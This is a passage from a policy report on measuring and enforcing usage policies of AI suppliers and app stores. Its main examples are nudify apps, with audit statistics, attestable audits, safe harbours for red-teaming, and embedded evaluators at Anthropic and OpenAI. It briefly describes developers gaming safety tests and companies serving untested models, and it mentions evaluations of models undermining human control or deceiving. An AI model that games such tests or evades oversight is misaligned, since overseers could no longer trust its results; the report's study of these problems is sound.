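The main objection to deception cases is that a company can be punished for breaking a promise but not for refusing to make one, so a cautious lawyer might advise deleting the promise. In the earlier imaginary example, the company's checks would cost $450,000 a year, including lost fees and mistakes. Suppose its published ban on nudify tools attracts $300,000 a year in business from careful customers, and ignoring violations would bring an expected penalty of $500,000.

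| Choice | If the law punishes only broken promises | If the law requires action regardless of promises |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the ban and enforce it | –$150,000 | –$150,000 |
| Publish the ban and ignore violations | –$200,000 | –$200,000 |
| Drop the ban | $0 | –$500,000 |

A company does best to drop its ban if the law punishes only broken promises, but to enforce it if the law requires action either way. The objection that punishing broken promises discourages bans is therefore weakest for nudify tools, where Britain's ban and the Take It Down Act apply whatever a company's policy contains. The FTC accused Aylo of unfair practices as well as deception, and the unfairness charge did not depend on Aylo's promises. The objection is strongest for lawful uses that a company chooses to forbid, such as campaign material, because no other law would restrict them if the company dropped its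 ban.

There is little evidence of such a retreat. Aylo and Meta are poor tests because they now have legal obligations to do more. After its $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026, Meta urged competitors to adopt similar child safety measures, Levy reports. A company under strict rules has good reason to want its rivals under them too. OpenAI did reportedly delete its ban on military uses in 2024, but to win partnerships rather than because a regulator had punished it.

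OpenAI's latest policy took effect about five weeks after the states sued. It added an approval requirement for some customers, so in that respect OpenAI promised more. But OpenAI may have drafted the change before the lawsuits, and one clause is too little evidence to show how lawsuits affect policies. A better test would compare archived policies from many companies before and after a major case, including companies that weren't sued.

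Such a comparison should cover vaguer wording as well as deleted bans. OpenAI already writes that it "may" notify users of its reasons for acting against them, a statement that is almost impossible to break. A company worried about deception claims could keep its whole list of banned uses and replace "we remove" with "we may remove". Counting restrictions, as Klyman did, would miss this change.

### Which laws have changed conduct

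Court orders have the clearest effects so far, because they name a company and specify what it must do. The Aylo order and the New Mexico judgment both include outside supervision, though neither concerns an AI supplier. The DSA has changed what companies disclose, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's European moderation figures, but there is little sign that its duty of diligence has made nudify tools harder to find.

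The Take It Down Act may have contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people, which Civitai introduced a year before the Act's removal duty began. A count of requests and removal times could show whether platforms now meet the 48-hour deadline.

The British ban on nudify tools, ChatGPT's designation and the accord's audits are all too recent to judge. The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits against OpenAI could affect usage policies more than any of these, because they may establish how specific a safety claim must be to legally bind the company that makes it.

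## How to measure enforcement and make it reliable

A regulator judging whether a company enforces its rules diligently needs a way to measure enforcement. It could start by turning a rule into a test that two people would score the same way.

### One rule rewritten as a test

Google's *Inappropriate Content*, the page of Google Play rules that covers nudify apps, bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". A separate line bans non-consensual sexual content made with "deepfake or similar technology". An app can break the first rule by advertising that it undresses people, even if it can't, while a photo editor can break the second without mentioning nudity. A test of enforcement therefore has to cover both what an app claims and what it can do.

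The table gives one possible version. Its numbers are illustrative, not Google's.

| Element | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | One version of one app in one country's store |
| Claims | The listing, the app's own screens and its ads on any platform; one explicit offer to undress people is a failure |
| Test inputs | Photos of four AI-generated adults: a man and a woman with light skin, and a man and a woman with dark skin. For each, a plain request to undress the person, an indirect request, and a face swap onto an AI-generated nude body. The tester makes every request twice, from a new account with paid features unlocked |
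| Pass mark | No picture shows bare genitals, buttocks or a woman's nipples, even blurred; two people judge separately |
| Unclear errors | Repeat with a harmless request. If that works, the app blocked the nudity; if not, record it as untested |
| Deadline | The store suspends the app within 72 hours of first receiving evidence of a failure |
| Retest date | A random day in the next 30 days, and after every update to the image features |

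The four kinds of person and the treatment of unclear errors come from the face-swap audit by Daffalla and colleagues. The check on outside advertising matches Google's stated practice. Aquino (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, writes that Google acts against apps that advertise "nudifying" on any platform, even if the apps can't do it. Aquino's example of an indirect request is asking a model to "visualize a beach scene where clothes have vanished".

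An app with all three features would face 24 attempts. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of producing a nude picture, the chance of getting at least one would be 92% with 24 attempts, compared with 34% with four.

The pass mark leaves out the disputed bikini pictures so that Kindroid and the Tech Transparency Project could at least agree on how many apps produce nudity. An auditor can count the bikini pictures separately.

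### Illustration 1: a detector that is usually right

Suppose 0.5% of a service's 10 million accounts break a rule. The service's detector finds 80% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other accounts. The company bans every flagged account.

| | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 40,000 | 49,750 | 89,750 |
| Not banned | 10,000 | 9,900,250 | 9,910,250 |
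| All accounts | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 40,000 out of 89,750, or about 45%, so most of the banned users did nothing wrong. This happens even though the detector clears 99.5% of innocent users, because there are 199 innocent users for every violator. If the violation were rarer, with only 0.05% of accounts breaking the rule, the same detector's precision would be about 7%.

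The company could have staff check each flag before a ban. At five minutes per flag, the checks would take about 7,500 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly four people. The company could also tune the detector to make a tenth as many false flags. That would raise precision to 89% if the detector still caught as many violators, but a stricter detector would probably miss more of them.

### Illustration 2: no violations in 300 tests

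If an auditor draws 300 apps at random from a store's full list of image apps and all of them pass, the store may still contain apps that fail. If 1% of its image apps were failures, a random sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In a store with 20,000 image apps, up to about 200 could still fail.

Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives an approximate upper limit on the rate, so the auditor would need about 3,000 clean tests to show that it is below 0.1%.

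The calculation also assumes that the test catches every bad app. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.25%. The apps have to be chosen at random, so 300 search results for "photo editor" would not be a valid sample.

### Illustration 3: two audits that overlap

Audit A finds 50 nudify apps in a store. Audit B finds 40, of which 20 were also in audit A. Audit A therefore caught half of the apps that B found. If it caught half of all the nudify apps in the store, its 50 apps imply a total of about 100:

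50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100

The two audits found 70 different apps between them, out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 30 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a range of roughly 76 to 121.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- No nudify apps entered or left the store between the audits.
- Both teams used the same definition and recognized apps that had changed their names.
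- Being in audit A made an app neither more nor less likely to be in audit B.
- All the apps were about equally easy to find.

Real audits often break the last two. If both teams search for "undress", they will find the same obvious apps. An overlap of 30 instead of 20 would cut the estimate to 67, even though the number of apps in the store had not changed. Both teams may also miss apps that show their explicit features only to customers who arrive through an ad. The estimate is usually better treated as a minimum, and it is more useful if the teams use different methods, such as one searching the store and the other following ads.

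### Which failure each proposal addresses

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Outsiders don't know the prevalence or the detection rate | Meta and YouTube, for posts and videos |
| Capability tests before listing | Reviewers rely on an app's description | Google Play |
| Identity checks | Banned users return under new names | Mastercard for adult sellers, Google for advertisers |
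| Shared warnings | A tool that loses one supplier moves to another | Card networks; Anthropic with other developers and cloud hosts |
| Published time to action and reappearance | A late or brief removal counts as a success | EU reports include some response times |
| Reasons and appeals | Innocent users lose access | EU law requires reasons from hosts, and appeals systems from all but small online platforms |
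| Cryptographic proof of a test | A company tests one model and serves another | Researchers, in a prototype |

### Random samples

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years. Meta takes a random sample of content views on Facebook, and its reviewers judge whether the content broke the rules. In the third quarter of 2020, Meta reported that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. YouTube publishes a similar measure for all its rules combined, which was 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views at the end of 2020. In 2022, the accounting firm EY published an audit of Meta's enforcement figures and found them fairly stated.

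These figures show that a large company can measure prevalence and have an outsider check the arithmetic. But Meta's own staff decide what counts as hate speech, so measured prevalence can fall because they have become more lenient. An outside team should judge at least part of the sample.

Outside reviewers can use the same sample to estimate the detection rate. Suppose they examined 10,000 random accounts from illustration 1. They would expect to find about 50 violators, and could then look up how many the company's detector had flagged. If it had flagged 40, the detection rate would be about 80%. The company would have to draw the sample before banning anyone, or the violators it had already caught would be missing from the sample.

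Random sampling requires a complete list to draw from. App stores, cloud hosts and model developers have one, but a tester who writes forbidden requests does not, because the possibilities are effectively unlimited, as Hussain notes of surveillance requests. Measuring how often people ask for forbidden help requires sampling real conversations.

Reviewing a sample of accounts raises the hardest privacy problem. Reviewing 10,000 of 10 million accounts exposes one user in a thousand, nearly all of them innocent. This is far less intrusive than having staff read everything, but a hospital may still reasonably refuse it. The company could exclude such customers and publish what share of its business it left out. App stores can test apps without any customer's data, so they have the weakest excuse for not publishing a prevalence figure.

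### Testing apps before and after listing

Aquino writes that Google Play tests AI apps repeatedly, before and after listing them, and has reviewed thousands for protections against non-consensual intimate images. Developers must give reviewers access to every AI feature, including paid ones and those available only in certain countries. With that access, reviewers could test paid features, which the Tech Transparency Project's January audit did not.

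Google's tests are the most direct remedy for apps that look harmless but make nude pictures on request. But Aquino's post, from August 2026, doesn't give the pass mark or say how many apps failed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the tests are. In October, the Tech Transparency Project still found nudify apps in Google's store. Google may not have tested those apps yet, or they may have passed.

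Testing before listing also can't catch an app that shows reviewers a harmless version, so the store has to test the app again later, reaching it through the app's own ads. The main drawback is delay, and Aquino warns that reviews and appeals may sometimes take longer. The tests are cheap, as the face-swap audit's spending on apps shows.

A developer who knows the test can prepare for it, for example by making an app block four familiar test photos but still undress everyone else. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that evaluates AI models, keeps some of its tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. It also puts unique markers in its tests to spot leaks, and reports only overall scores so that developers can't train for particular tasks. An app store could generate new faces for each round of testing and keep a few old ones for comparison. If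 an app blocked the old faces but not the new ones, its developer had probably prepared for the test.

This secrecy conflicts with fairness, because a developer who is told only that an app failed can't fix the fault or contest the decision. The store could show the developer the picture the app failed on and then stop testing with it. The store would lose little, because new AI-generated photos cost almost nothing.

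### Identity checks and shared warnings

Identity checks make it harder for an expelled developer to return as a newcomer. Google credits advertiser verification with helping to reduce wrongful suspensions, so better identification may also protect honest customers. But a determined operator can hire someone else to register for them, and every check creates another store of identity documents for thieves to target.

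The burden of verification is easier to justify for businesses that pass a service on to others. One verified reseller may serve thousands of users, while a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay puts few other people at risk. OpenAI's November policy roughly follows this distinction by requiring approval only for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models.

No company alone can stop a customer it has banned from turning to another supplier, but shared warnings can help. The most reliable warnings identify a file or an account rather than a person. For example, the hashes of Civitai's deleted models reveal nothing about the people who uploaded them.

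Sharing can also multiply mistakes. If the company in illustration 1 sent its raw flags to five other suppliers, 49,750 innocent users might lose six services instead of one. Suppliers should share only confirmed cases, with the evidence and an expiry date, and tell every recipient if they later reverse the decision. Each recipient should also check the case against its own rule, because its policy may allow what the sender's forbids.

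### Published figures, reasons and appeals

Companies should publish how long they take to act on a violation, measured both from when it began and from when the supplier first had evidence of it. For apps, the store's records contain the listing date and the date of the first complaint.

To measure how often removed apps reappear, a store could check all of them after 30 and 90 days and publish the share that had returned. It would need to match code, servers and payment details as well as names. It would still miss anyone who changed all of these, so the figure would be a minimum. A store that searched more thoroughly would also report more returns, so it should describe its matching method alongside the result.

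Outside scoring can encourage companies to publish such figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that in the 2024 round, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and several clarified how they enforce their usage policies. But the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the Index may explain part of that drop, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. This is a good argument for requiring companies to publish the most important figures.

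Giving reasons and allowing appeals helps people who know that a company has made a mistake and are willing to argue. But appeals are a poor measure of how often mistakes happen. Anthropic's overturn rate, for example, covers only the users who appealed. An independent reviewer could instead recheck a random sample of bans. In illustration 1, about 166 of every 300 bans would be wrong, so even a small sample would reveal the problem.

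Companies worry that detailed reasons teach offenders how to avoid detection. They can reduce that risk by naming the rule and the conduct without revealing how they detected it. For example, "You offered an app that undresses people" lets an innocent developer respond to the specific accusation without giving a guilty one new information.

### Proof that a test took place

A company can announce that its model passed a safety test and then give customers a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rule this out using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look inside.

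1. The auditor loads an encrypted test into the sealed environment, and the developer loads an encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The environment computes a digital fingerprint of both, runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the two fingerprints.
3. The signed statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model in a sealed environment, the customer's software can check that its fingerprint matches the tested one.

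This also makes the test harder to game, because the developer never sees the questions. The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The method made little difference to the rate of toxic answers, which was 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip. But the prototype produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much.

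A short test would still cost only a few dollars. The fourth step would be the expensive one, because the company would have to run every customer's conversation this way. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. Everyone would also have to trust the maker of the sealed hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon, itself a supplier of AI models.

This method solves a fairly small part of the problem for usage policies. The proof covers how a model answers, but not whether the company bans the person who asked. In an app store, an auditor can download the app that customers use, so the method would be more useful where a regulator needs a confidential test of a model that the public can't reach.

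### Protecting outside testers

Outside testers often have to make requests that look like violations, so a company may ban them or threaten to sue for breach of its terms. Bans also distort the results. If a company bans a tester after the tenth of 300 requests, the other 290 results are missing, so the companies with the best monitoring may be the hardest to study.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asks AI developers to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend the testers' accounts (a technical safe harbour). The paper argues that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because they are not independent of the companies' interests.

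Companies have mostly responded to the demand for outside testing by choosing the testers themselves. OpenAI's current policy still forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Google Play takes reports from specialist groups through what Aquino calls its Priority Flagger Program, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected evaluators inside access. These arrangements can produce good research, but they don't protect a journalist or graduate student who tests a product without asking its maker first.

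A promise never to ban testers would make it hard for them to learn whether the company would have caught them. A university or regulator could solve this by registering the test accounts and keeping the list secret from the company, so that its monitoring treats them like any other account. If the company banned one, the registrar would reveal the test, and the company would record the detection and restore the account. Because testers would have to register beforehand, a real offender couldn't claim to be a researcher after getting caught.

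A safe harbour promise binds only the company that makes it, so a tester studying one app may need several, for example from OpenAI, Apple and a cloud host. Companies also can't give permission to break criminal law, which rules out independent tests that might produce images of child abuse. Testers have a duty not to cause harm themselves. The app store auditors, for example, used AI-generated people to avoid making fake nudes of real women.

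### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to internal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. An evaluator with such access could in principle see which accounts a company had flagged and how it responded.

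The announced scope of embedded evaluation at Anthropic could include a review of how the company enforces its usage policies. METR assesses the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. The consulting firm Accenture is also taking part, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing model safeguards as part of Accenture's work. It also says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company "is keeping its safety commitments". A published ban on nudify tools could reasonably count as such a commitment, but neither description specifically includes a review of bans, missed violations or business customers.

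The first phase of OpenAI's embedded assessments doesn't appear to cover misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the initial work focuses on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. This work is important, but it won't measure how many scammers or nudify apps OpenAI misses.

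Even with a wider scope, the terms of access would matter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Such restrictions could seriously limit evaluations of usage policy enforcement, because the evidence that a company knowingly left a violation in place may exist only in staff discussions.

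According to its statement in Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which is a valuable safeguard, although readers would learn only that something was missing.

Anthropic has formally given outside reviewers more independence. It had the right to veto METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that under the new terms, Anthropic can't block publication but can require redactions in set categories, including customer data.

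Redactions can still remove a lot. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is much weaker for enforcement figures, because a competitor would learn little about building a model from the number of scammers Anthropic failed to catch.

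Both companies could ask the evaluators to cover usage policies too, without publishing anything about individual customers. An evaluator would draw a random sample of accounts, compare it with the enforcement log, and recheck a sample of bans. The public report would need to include only the prevalence, detection rate, precision and time to action for each broad rule.
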